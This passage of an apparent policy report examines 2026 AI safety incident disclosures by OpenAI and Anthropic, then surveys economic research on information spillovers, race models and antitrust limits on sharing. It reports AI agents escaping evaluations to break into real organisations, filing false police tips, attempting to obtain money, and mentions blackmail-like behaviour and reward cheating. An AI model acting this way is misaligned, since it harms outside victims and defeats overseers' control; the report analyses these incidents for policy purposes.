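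Neither revision is grounds for criticism. To warn others in time, a company has to publish before it is certain, and it will get some things wrong. Readers therefore need the corrections as well as the first report, but California makes corrections optional.

### Why Anthropic's risk rating rose

In its second Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats that the reason was increased uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

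That phrase does not identify whose disclosures Anthropic meant. OpenAI had made one on July 21 and Anthropic another on July 30. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several labs, made a third on August 4. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that models from both companies had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's tests.

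Readers of the Risk Report have drawn different conclusions about why Anthropic raised the rating. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change primarily to the institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* suggests that OpenAI's disclosure played a role. Anthropic had argued that severe, widespread misalignment was unlikely to arise in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave. The post paraphrases Anthropic as saying it had become less confident of this since the Hugging Face breach. So OpenAI's disclosure probably entered Anthropic's reasoning. But the argument it weakened was one of many, so this does not establish that the disclosure changed the overall rating.

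The report's dates and wording make the change even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that the report covered events only up to July 15, before any of the three disclosures, so Anthropic went past its own cut-off to consider them. The company also wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". Anthropic published a review of the draft that it had requested from a Claude model with access to internal documents. In it, Claude described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company".

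A rival can learn from this that the summer's incidents made Anthropic less sure of itself, but not how much less sure or which incident changed people's minds the most.

Anthropic itself lacked important information when it published the Risk Report, ten days after the UK institute's statement. It had raised its rating after learning the institute's main finding, but the institute still had the details of its tests on Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

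### The other labs

Anthropic encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. Google had a particular reason to do one, because its researchers, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, had worked with academics on ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents got out. Anthropic's response to the news does not show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI searched their own records.

Outsiders also could not tell from a lab's silence whether it had searched and found nothing, found something embarrassing, or never looked. A lab that found nothing might stay silent because it has little reason to announce the result, while an embarrassing finding gives it an obvious reason not to.

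Anthropic had the same problem with another disclosure. In its August Risk Report, it admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access during that time and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It said it was publishing such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

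Outside reviewers may provide some comparison between labs. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved in the breach, and Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. If METR sees both companies' transcripts, it can compare the two sets of incidents, which neither company can do. What other labs learn from that will depend on what the companies let METR publish, as it did with METR's earlier report on four companies.

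### What stayed inside the companies

Anthropic said on July 30 that it would release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and that it could not yet release more without exposing the organisations its models had broken into. Members of Congress wanted more than that. In a letter of August 10 from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. Their follow-up letter, also from the Office of Rep. Casar, listed questions that they thought Anthropic had still not fully answered:

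- which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered;
- whether the three incidents were the only ones;
- whether anyone had warned the company beforehand;
- what instructions the models received, and what their written reasoning showed;
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came.

The first two matter most for estimating how often such incidents happen. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate means little unless we know which models and tests the total includes. If most of the runs used older models that could not have broken into anything, the rate for the newest ones could be much higher. Without those details, another lab cannot sensibly add these figures to its own.

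Anthropic's Risk Report also left out one incident entirely. Claude, which reviewed the draft, judged the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract description of it. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but did not add such a description. There may be good security reasons for the redaction, but other labs cannot look for a failure when they don't know what kind it was.

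In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two more incidents. One involved 20 incomplete visa applications, and the other involved a false tip to the police, which the company found only about two months later. As described, neither looks like a critical safety incident under the state laws. The White House demanded immediate disclosure from AI developers the same month, so these disclosures may not have been entirely voluntary.

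### What a wider mandate would have added

If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, a report on the June 27 alert would have been due on June 30, and one on the early-July compromise of OpenAI's own systems by about July 7. In principle, a warning could have come before the main attack began on July 8.

In practice, mandatory disclosure probably would not have prevented the breach. The staff who saw the June alert did not think it was serious enough to stop the evaluation, so they might not have recognised it as a near miss. OpenAI did investigate the early-July event and would have had something definite to report. But it believed it had fixed the problem, and a government office with a day to read the report probably would not have realised that it had not.

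The other labs had more to gain from an earlier warning. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. If it had received a usable warning on July 7 and acted as quickly, it would have found its own incidents two weeks earlier. But an agency would have had to pass the warning on, and none of the state laws provides for that. If the breach had been reportable in California and nobody had published anything, rivals would have had to wait for an anonymised summary in January 2027 at the earliest. The notice to the EU did not solve this problem either. European officials may have a fuller account than the public does, but Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement with starting its review.

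A mandate would matter more where no victim notices the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published it, which put pressure on OpenAI. As far as Anthropic could establish, the organisations that Claude broke into had detected nothing, so the public might never have heard about those incidents if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic chose to publish six days after finding them, but a law that covered unauthorised access without injury would also apply to a lab that preferred to say nothing.

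Even that law would have produced no report from Anthropic before July 24, because the company did not know what its models had done. To get the information sooner, a law would have to make labs search for failures as well as report them. It could, for example, require each lab to check its own records after a serious incident at another lab and report the result even if it finds nothing, so that regulators at least know which labs have checked.

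## What investors learn about one firm from another's disclosures

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, people had reason to worry about Anthropic's models too, and Anthropic soon found that the worry was justified. Economists call it an information spillover when people learn about other firms from one firm's disclosure. They have studied spillovers mostly in stock markets, where investors have money at stake and every trade is recorded. That research gives some idea of how much people could learn about one AI developer from another's mandatory disclosures.

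### How far one firm's risk reveals another's

Suppose investors are unsure how much two labs, A and B, will lose to safety failures. Their beliefs about each lab's risk have the same variance, *s*², and the two risks have correlation *r*. They then learn A's risk exactly, and it is higher than they expected by an amount *d*. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, their estimate for B should rise by *rd*, and the variance of their beliefs about B falls to

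*s*²(1 − *r*²)

Learning about A therefore reduces the variance of investors' estimate for B by a share *r*². Suppose investors expected each lab to lose $2 billion a year, and A's true figure turns out to be $4 billion. With *r* = 0.5, they should now expect B to lose $3 billion, and the variance of that estimate falls by 25%. The reduction rises steeply with the correlation, from 4% at *r* = 0.2 to 81% at *r* = 0.9.

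Real disclosures are noisier than this. If only half the variation in what labs publish reflects differences in risk, the 25% falls to 12.5%.

Averaging labs' estimates is less useful when their errors are correlated. Correlation between the risks themselves helps, though, because investors can learn about one lab from another's disclosure when the same things make both risky. OpenAI and Anthropic ran similar cybersecurity tests on similar models, which suggests that this correlation, *r*, is fairly high for that kind of failure. It may be much lower for theft by an employee.

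### What share prices show

Researchers usually measure spillovers with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use this to predict the shares' return on the day of an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the "abnormal return", is an estimate of the announcement's effect on the price. Other news arrives on the same day, so researchers average over many announcements.

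Foster (1981), in *Intra-Industry Information Transfers Associated with Earnings Releases*, found that when one company released its earnings, the share prices of others in its industry moved too. The effect was strongest for companies that earned much of their revenue in the same line of business. Investors were evidently treating one company's results as news about the others.

Bad news about one company can also be good news for another. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Companies that sold security products gained about 1.4%, presumably because investors expected other companies to buy more protection. An incident at one AI lab could likewise bring customers to a rival while making investors more worried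 about the rival's own models. If the rival's share price didn't move, the two effects might have cancelled out.

### When a close rival goes public

Kim and Ljungqvist (2021), in *Information Externalities Among Listed Firms*, avoided this problem by measuring liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a share. Dealers quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. They widen the gap between the two, called the bid-ask spread, to protect themselves against trading with somebody better informed. The spread therefore narrows when investors' knowledge becomes more equal, whether the news is good or bad.

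The researchers also needed large, sudden disclosures by one firm that did not coincide with new rules for its rivals. Private American companies publish very little about themselves, but to sell shares to the public they must file a Form S-1. It contains the company's prospectus and often runs to hundreds of pages on its finances, strategy, customers and risks. When Facebook filed one in 2012, for example, Google's investors could read for the first time about a close competitor's online advertising business.

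Kim and Ljungqvist used a comparison of how companies describe their products in their annual reports to find each listed firm's five closest peers. When one of those peers filed an S-1 between 1996 and 2017, Kim and Ljungqvist matched the listed firm with another that had similar liquidity over the previous two quarters but no close peer filing around that time. This gave them 6,649 matched pairs.

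Investors did read the filings. Among people who looked up a listed firm's documents in the regulator's database, 58% also looked at its close peer's S-1 within a month, compared with 12% for the matched firms.

In the quarter of the filing, the listed firm's bid-ask spread narrowed by about 3% compared with its match. This is a modest gain, equivalent to a spread falling from 1% of the share price to 0.97%. The gain was larger when the S-1 contained more novel information and absent when the filing company was only a distant peer, which suggests that investors were responding to the information. The gain disappeared after one quarter.

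The change in the listed firms' own disclosure lasted longer. Before the filing, 23% of them gave investors guidance about future earnings. That share rose by 1.6 percentage points in the filing quarter and by 2.9 points over the following year, relative to the matched firms. They also published more detailed accounts and more reports of current events. When a mandate on some firms leads others to disclose more voluntarily, the effect is called crowding in, though research on German firms has found the opposite.

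The leading AI labs are close peers of one another. When a firm in Kim and Ljungqvist's sample and the company filing to go public were close peers of each other, the rise in the firm's guidance was about three times as large in the filing quarter, but its gain in liquidity was smaller, possibly because a company writing a prospectus avoids telling investors much about a rival it watches closely. The effects also faded with repetition, and by the third time a close peer filed, neither liquidity nor guidance changed detectably. Investors may therefore learn less about the other labs each time another one goes public.

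More information did not produce agreement, either. Analysts' forecasts became more informative, but forecasts for the same company also spread further apart.

Companies choose when to go public, so the timing of these filings was not random, although the matching and the test with distant peers make other explanations less likely. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to AI risk, because the firms mostly volunteered more about earnings, which investors reward them for explaining. A lab could respond to a rival's prospectus by publishing more about its revenue and still say nothing about its near misses.

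Investors gain most from peers' disclosures when they know little about the company itself, according to *Intertemporal Variation in the Externalities of Peer-Firm Disclosures*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Shroff, Verdi and Yost. They studied private companies issuing public bonds for the first time. In the year of issue, greater disclosure by peers lowered the yield, the return that lenders demanded, by 15%. By the third year, when the companies had published a lot about themselves, the effect had fallen to 2%.

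They found the same pattern before 2005, when American rules restricted what a listed company could disclose around a new share offering. Peers' disclosures mattered more to investors around these offerings, and the extra effect disappeared once a reform relaxed the restrictions.

The belief model gives a similar result. Suppose B's own disclosures have already removed 80% of the variance in investors' beliefs about B, and any errors in those disclosures are unrelated to A. Learning A's risk exactly, with *r* = 0.5, then cuts the remaining variance by about 6%, compared with 25% if B had disclosed nothing. Investors should therefore have learned more from Anthropic's prospectus about OpenAI, which was still private, than about Google's parent company, Alphabet. But OpenAI had no public share price to reflect what they learned.

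### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the filing's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

Most of what Anthropic told investors about the dangers of AI was already public. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that were becoming harder to monitor, and of behaviour resembling blackmail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the warnings unsurprising because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also described the three break-ins it had announced in July and a fourth that Muncaster (2026) had reported on September 10 in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

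The main news in Anthropic's filing was financial. According to *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026), the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The loss was less serious than it sounds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it to an accounting rule that made the company revalue certain notes as its own value rose, and points out that cash flow for the period was positive.

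Mowshowitz also listed the main points for readers who already knew Anthropic well, and two of them bear on risk. The company would not slow frontier development on its own, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its AI. Investors could learn something about other labs from this, because if a company founded largely over safety concerns thinks it cannot slow down alone, its competitors probably think so too.

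Much of the rest was boilerplate, such as warnings about losing key staff or running into new regulations. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue over omitted risks, but they have much less reason to say how likely each one is. An investor who reads that a catastrophe "could" happen, with no probability attached, has little basis for revising an estimate of Anthropic's risk, let alone OpenAI's.

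Mills called Anthropic's prospectus unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger quite a lot. They were probably using different standards, since the warnings were extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders had said elsewhere.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, "even if our own models do not cause such harm". Such an incident could turn regulators or customers against all AI companies, hurting Anthropic whether or not its models had the same flaw. Investors have to worry about both the backlash and a shared flaw, but a safety engineer mainly needs to know whether the flaw is shared, and a fall in the share price would not reveal that.

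### How other AI shares moved

AI shares rose on the day of the filing. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 신청에 뉴욕증시 상승⋯나스닥 0.83%↑*, reported that the Nasdaq index closed up 0.83% and the chipmaker Nvidia up 2.39%, and linked the gains to relief at how much cash Anthropic held. If Nvidia's shares normally moved one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for about 1.2 points of Nvidia's rise, and the other 1.1 points or so would be its abnormal return.

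Little can be inferred from that figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Rise as Anthropic Files IPO Registration Statement* (2026) noted that oil prices were falling the same day on hopes of calmer relations between the United States and Iran. Investors were also waiting for an interest-rate decision and the results of several large technology companies. Nvidia supplies AI companies and is not a rival lab, so news that Anthropic has plenty of money is good for Nvidia regardless of what the prospectus contains about safety.

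Shares rose again on November 19, after Anthropic sold its stock at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. In early trading, Nvidia was up 3.7% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was up 8%. The Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies toward its first gain in 6 days* (2026) attributed the gains to strong demand for Anthropic's shares.

None of these price moves shows how investors responded to the risk factors alone. Investors may have had little to respond to, since they could have read most of the warnings months earlier. A surprising safety disclosure on a day with little other news would make a better test. When OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, neither it nor Anthropic was listed, and companies such as Alphabet have so many other businesses that a change in the risk from their AI models might barely affect the share price. Now that Anthropic's shares trade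 publicly, researchers can at least measure how their price changes after the next serious incident at another lab.

### Losses to shareholders and harm to others

Even a well-measured share-price reaction would mostly reflect what investors themselves could lose. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, a value that press reports had suggested for Anthropic before it went public, has a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes it out. Investors who understand this should value it about $15 billion lower. That reduction is the same whether the accident would do $2 trillion or $50 trillion of damage to other people, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A 1% drop is also easy to miss among ordinary daily price movements.

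Insurance premiums have a similar limit, because an insurer sets them according to the most it has agreed to pay. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported.

Some harms from AI never cost the developer anything. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, gives the examples of a doctor whose skills decline through relying on an algorithm and a content moderator traumatised by labelling toxic material. Chakravorti argues that the prospectus counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people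 its conduct affects. But that duty governs how Anthropic runs its business, while the risk factors are there to inform potential investors.

Share prices can rise as the danger grows. If a lab discloses that its new model is extremely good at finding flaws in software, investors may expect more sales, although the same ability would help attackers.

Interest rates might capture more of the harm to outsiders, because a catastrophe would affect nearly everyone who saves or borrows. People who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares US bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations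 of growth or thought that extreme outcomes had become less likely.

The study covers a small number of releases, and bond yields also respond to other factors, such as inflation and central banks. Investors often expect a release, so part of the reaction may come before the release date. Most importantly, expecting extinction and expecting extraordinary wealth push yields in the same direction, so a fall could mean that investors had become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it. The fall also would not show which lab had changed their minds.

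## What rivals do with disclosed knowledge

A rival lab can use an AI company's disclosure to change how it builds its models, whereas an investor can use it to buy or sell shares. The same document can lead the rival to avoid a mistake the company made, copy something that worked, and change its pace after learning that it is ahead or behind. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warned other labs to check their test environments and also showed them how good its agents had become at breaking into other companies' systems.

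The best evidence on mistakes and copying comes from drug development and from oil and gas, where companies leave detailed records of what they tried. The work on pace is mostly theoretical.

### Avoiding a rival's mistake

When a drug company abandons a drug, a rival with a similar one will face less competition if its own drug succeeds, but that drug may have the same flaw. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated these two effects using 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug aimed at one disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients.

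Krieger sorted rivals' failures by whether the failed drug treated the same disease and whether it used the same technology, meaning that it acted on the same biological target in the same way. The study then compared how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after such news with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, without it. The rate changed as follows:

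- same disease and same technology: up 109%;
- different disease, same technology: up 17%;
- same disease, different technology: no clear change on average.

So companies reacted mainly to what they learned about the technology from a rival's failure, and they reacted most when the rival's project closely resembled their own. They were no more likely to drop projects just before the news than at other times, which suggests they were responding to the news and not just finding the same flaw in their own drugs around the same time. Krieger's further checks for shared failures gave similar results.

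The 109% increase is from a low base. Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even after the most relevant kind of news they would have kept more than 97% of them. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run phase II trials for 3.7% more project-quarters, and that the learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. Companies with projects already in phase III did not respond to phase II failures, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

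News of failures may also make companies more willing to experiment. Projects with an above-average number of rivals using the same technology were 24% more likely to end at any given point in phase II. Krieger attributes this to companies starting riskier projects when they expect to learn early from rivals' trials if the idea is bad. This explanation is plausible, though crowded fields might attract weaker projects for other reasons.

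AI labs have less incentive than drug companies to heed such warnings. A drug company that ignores one wastes its own money, but when a lab ignores a rival's failed safeguard, most of the harm may fall on other people. Labs may still respond, as Anthropic did when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The gap between 109% and 17% suggests that labs need enough technical detail to tell whether a failure applies to them, which an annual count of anonymised incidents would not provide.

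### Copying what works

Shale gas companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release the gas. The chemicals affect how much gas a well produces, and companies used to keep their recipes secret. Some of the chemicals are toxic, so in February 2011 Pennsylvania began requiring companies to report the recipe for each well to the state regulator. Rivals could hardly get at these reports, because a visitor had to book weeks ahead and could read about 25 paper files a day. In April 2012, the state made companies post their recipes in a free online database.

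Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing?*, obtained the earlier reports too, so they knew which recipes rivals could see. Across 4,862 wells, different companies' recipes were more alike when the later driller could have seen the earlier recipe. Wells whose recipes resembled visible ones from the most productive companies produced more gas. For one company's otherwise average well, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance raised predicted output by 29%, from 403 to 520 thousand cubic feet per foot of well over six months.

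Using a recipe similar to a good one made no detectable difference if the driller could not have seen the good one. This is odd, since the chemicals should work equally well either way. Fetter and colleagues suggest that drillers also needed to know which recipes suited which rock, and that they could learn this from the database because it showed where each well was.

Experimentation fell after the recipes became public. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as experimental if its recipe did not fit any cluster of similar recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of such wells dropped from 6.6% to 3.8%. The most productive companies, whose experiments were copied most, also cut back. Under disclosure, a company still pays for its own failed experiments, but its rivals can copy the successful ones.

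This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of visible and hidden recipes, because a maturing industry might experiment less anyway. If disclosure did cause the fall in experimentation, the whole industry probably lost something. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found that novel drug candidates inspire more successful drugs later than incremental ones do.

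Pennsylvania let companies withhold chemicals they considered proprietary, but rivals still learned enough to copy. The redactions the state AI laws allow may therefore protect less than companies hope. The regulator, however, had been receiving the recipes for more than a year with little sign that they reached competitors. Fetter and colleagues point out that a competent regulator could achieve many of the safety benefits without publication, although the public would lose its right to know.

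Rivals can also benefit from a disclosure that doesn't explain how to make anything. Oil and gas companies listed in the United States and Canada must publish their proved reserves, the quantity they are at least 90% likely to recover. In *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions* (2021), Badia, Duro and colleagues studied 361 producers over the period 2002 to 2011. When one company reported that its reserves had doubled, a typical competitor's shares fell by just under 0.1% over three days, and the competitor's capital spending that year was higher by about 0.4% of its total assets. These effects are small, but each competitor sees many such announcements in a year.

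Competitors invested more after good news but not after bad news. They responded more strongly where the law lets whoever pumps the oil first keep it, even if it comes from a neighbor's connected deposit. Competitors that invested more in response to a disclosure later gained reserves and sales relative to the company that made it. After the two countries tightened their disclosure rules, the share prices of companies that had outdone their rivals also rose less when they announced it. So the harm to the disclosing companies seems real, though Badia and colleagues note that benefits such as cheaper capital could outweigh it.

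The reserve rules' effect on exploration is less clear. Companies should be less willing to look for oil if competitors moving in nearby make a discovery less profitable. But multinational producers shifted investment towards countries that had tightened their rules, which Badia and colleagues take as a sign of fiercer competition. The rules may therefore have increased competition without reducing companies' spending.

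Two labs can use the same training method, unlike a barrel of oil, which only one company can pump. Announcing that a model can do something new is more like reporting new oil reserves, because rivals learn where to focus their own efforts.

### Changing pace

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what happens when competing AI teams know how capable the others are. Their model works as follows:

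1. Each team has a capability *x*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

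Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what it expects the others to do. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's advantage in capability is *Δ*. The laggard can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than *Δ*. At *e* = 1 it gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever it can win with a safety level above zero. To prevent this, the leader must keep its own safety level no higher than *Δ*. For other values of *e* the limit is *Δ*/*e*, because a laggard that minds losing less will take fewer risks to win.

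If each team knows only its own capability, it cannot react to the gap. A weak team takes more risk because it is probably behind. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3, the model gives these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 1 | 0% |
| Their own capability | *x*/2 | 15% |
| Both teams' capabilities | *Δ* | 30% |

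The last two figures, 4/27 and 8/27, are averages of the winner's risk, 1 − *s*, over all the capabilities the teams might have. Public knowledge doubles the average risk because it makes every close race dangerous, even one between two strong teams. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

The result can reverse when the teams are less hostile. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is about 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Lower hostility makes the laggard less desperate to overtake the leader, so the leader can be safer with the same lead.

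The danger of public knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that the higher score always wins. When two teams are almost level, a tiny cut in safety decides who gets everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that allows for luck. If a team's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

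1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the team wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20.

Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is weaker when luck matters more, because cutting safety a little no longer makes a win nearly certain. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

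In another version of the model, where the loser's technology also causes part of the risk, both sides are less careful because each side's precautions partly benefit the other. That version seems closer to AI, where several labs run powerful systems at once.

Their historical examples fit both effects. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile numbers without proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have calmed that race. But when Sputnik publicly showed a narrow Soviet lead in October 1957, it pushed the United States to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, and a country can build missiles faster without building them less safely.

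A wide gap does not always make rivals more cautious, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states racing to deploy risky technology, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in earlier work a wider gap increased the risk when hostility was high.

### How labs might react to each other's progress

Whether capability disclosures would make AI labs less careful depends on how much a small lead is worth. It may not be worth much if labs keep overtaking each other, but it could be worth a great deal if the first lab to automate its own research gets further and further ahead. Anthropic has warned investors about falling behind in using AI to improve AI, which suggests its managers take the second possibility seriously.

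Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when developers can predict how effort turns into progress. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published could make a lead more decisive, because they give rivals a rough idea of who is ahead and suggest that further investment will bring fairly predictable progress.

The state laws largely avoid this problem, because by the time a model's test results must be public, rivals can test the model themselves. A law that forced labs to publish capability forecasts would be more likely to speed up the race.

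In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races. They paired up participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

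The researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, players were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. All the players could follow the race, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the score would have made them safer. But it suggests that reporting a rival's unsafe development could encourage others to copy it.

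Disclosures about risk could also affect how fast rivals advance AI. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a race in which the danger from a technology persists after companies stop advancing it. A high level of risk then does not restrain them, and may even prolong the race, because they have less of a future to protect. They slow down only if each further advance adds enough risk. A lab might therefore keep going after learning that AI is already dangerous, but stop if it learned that the next model would be much more dangerous. In the paper's basic model, by contrast, stopping removes the risk, and higher risk always shortens the race.

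A leader might also trade knowledge for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A mandate that made the leader publish everything would leave it with less to offer.

### Which disclosures help whom

Fetter and colleagues distinguish disclosures about performance from disclosures about how a company makes its product. A hygiene grade shows diners how clean a restaurant's kitchen is without revealing its recipes, whereas the fracking reports did reveal companies' recipes. AI test results are mostly about performance, so they give rivals little to copy. But in the race models, disclosing performance can increase risk, so a disclosure that gives rivals little to copy can still be risky.

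Disclosing information about failures has the best balance of benefits and risks. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. warn about openness, but the information they compare as public or private is how capable each team is, not how to make the technology safer. Their warnings therefore do not apply to publishing the cause of an accident. The table gives a rough judgement of who gains from different kinds of information.

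| Information | Value for safety | Value to competitors | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a safeguard failed and how to check for the same fault | High | Low | Low once labs have fixed it |
| The exact way to get round a safeguard | High for labs with the same weakness | Low | High |
| The fact that a model has a dangerous capability | High, especially for governments and defenders | Moderate, because it proves that the capability is possible | Moderate |
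| The prompts and tools that bring out the capability | High for evaluators | Moderate | High |
| Scores and forecasts for unreleased models | High for planning | High | Low |
| A training method that makes models more capable | Usually low | High | Low, unless they train models |

A failed safeguard can belong in either of the first two rows. Advice to check whether graders can read the model's reasoning is useful to every lab and gives an attacker almost no help. A list of questions that get past a filter on biological weapons is also useful to labs, but publishing it before they have all fixed the weakness would be reckless. Labs could receive the details first, and the public could receive a general description later.

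When a disclosure concerns a dangerous capability, the amount of detail matters most. If a model can break into well-defended networks, network defenders need to know soon, and a short statement is enough for them to start preparing. Evaluators at other labs need to know how the tests worked, but an attacker would want the same information.

Training methods are the hardest to sort because some affect both safety and performance. Anthropic's finding that cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm helps other labs avoid dangerous models and build ones that do what customers ask. Anthropic published it anyway, and the commercial benefit to rivals is a poor reason to keep such a finding secret. The case for secrecy is stronger for a method that mainly makes models more capable, since publishing it could narrow the gap between labs as well as give away an advantage.

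### What competition law allows

Labs that want to exchange such information directly have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can be part of such an agreement. The American Action Forum cites Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and circulated it among them. The Justice Department alleged that this had enabled the producers to raise prices and reduce output, and the case ended in a settlement.

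A company that publishes a report because a statute requires it to is generally not making an agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law therefore matters mostly for voluntary sharing and for anything the companies later decide together.

American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject, as the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026) recounts. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for some collaborations. According to DLA Piper (2026), the agencies had also withdrawn healthcare policy statements that protected certain exchanges of information. Companies in other industries had relied on those statements too.

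On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new guidance. Information and data sharing was one of the topics, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The agencies extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

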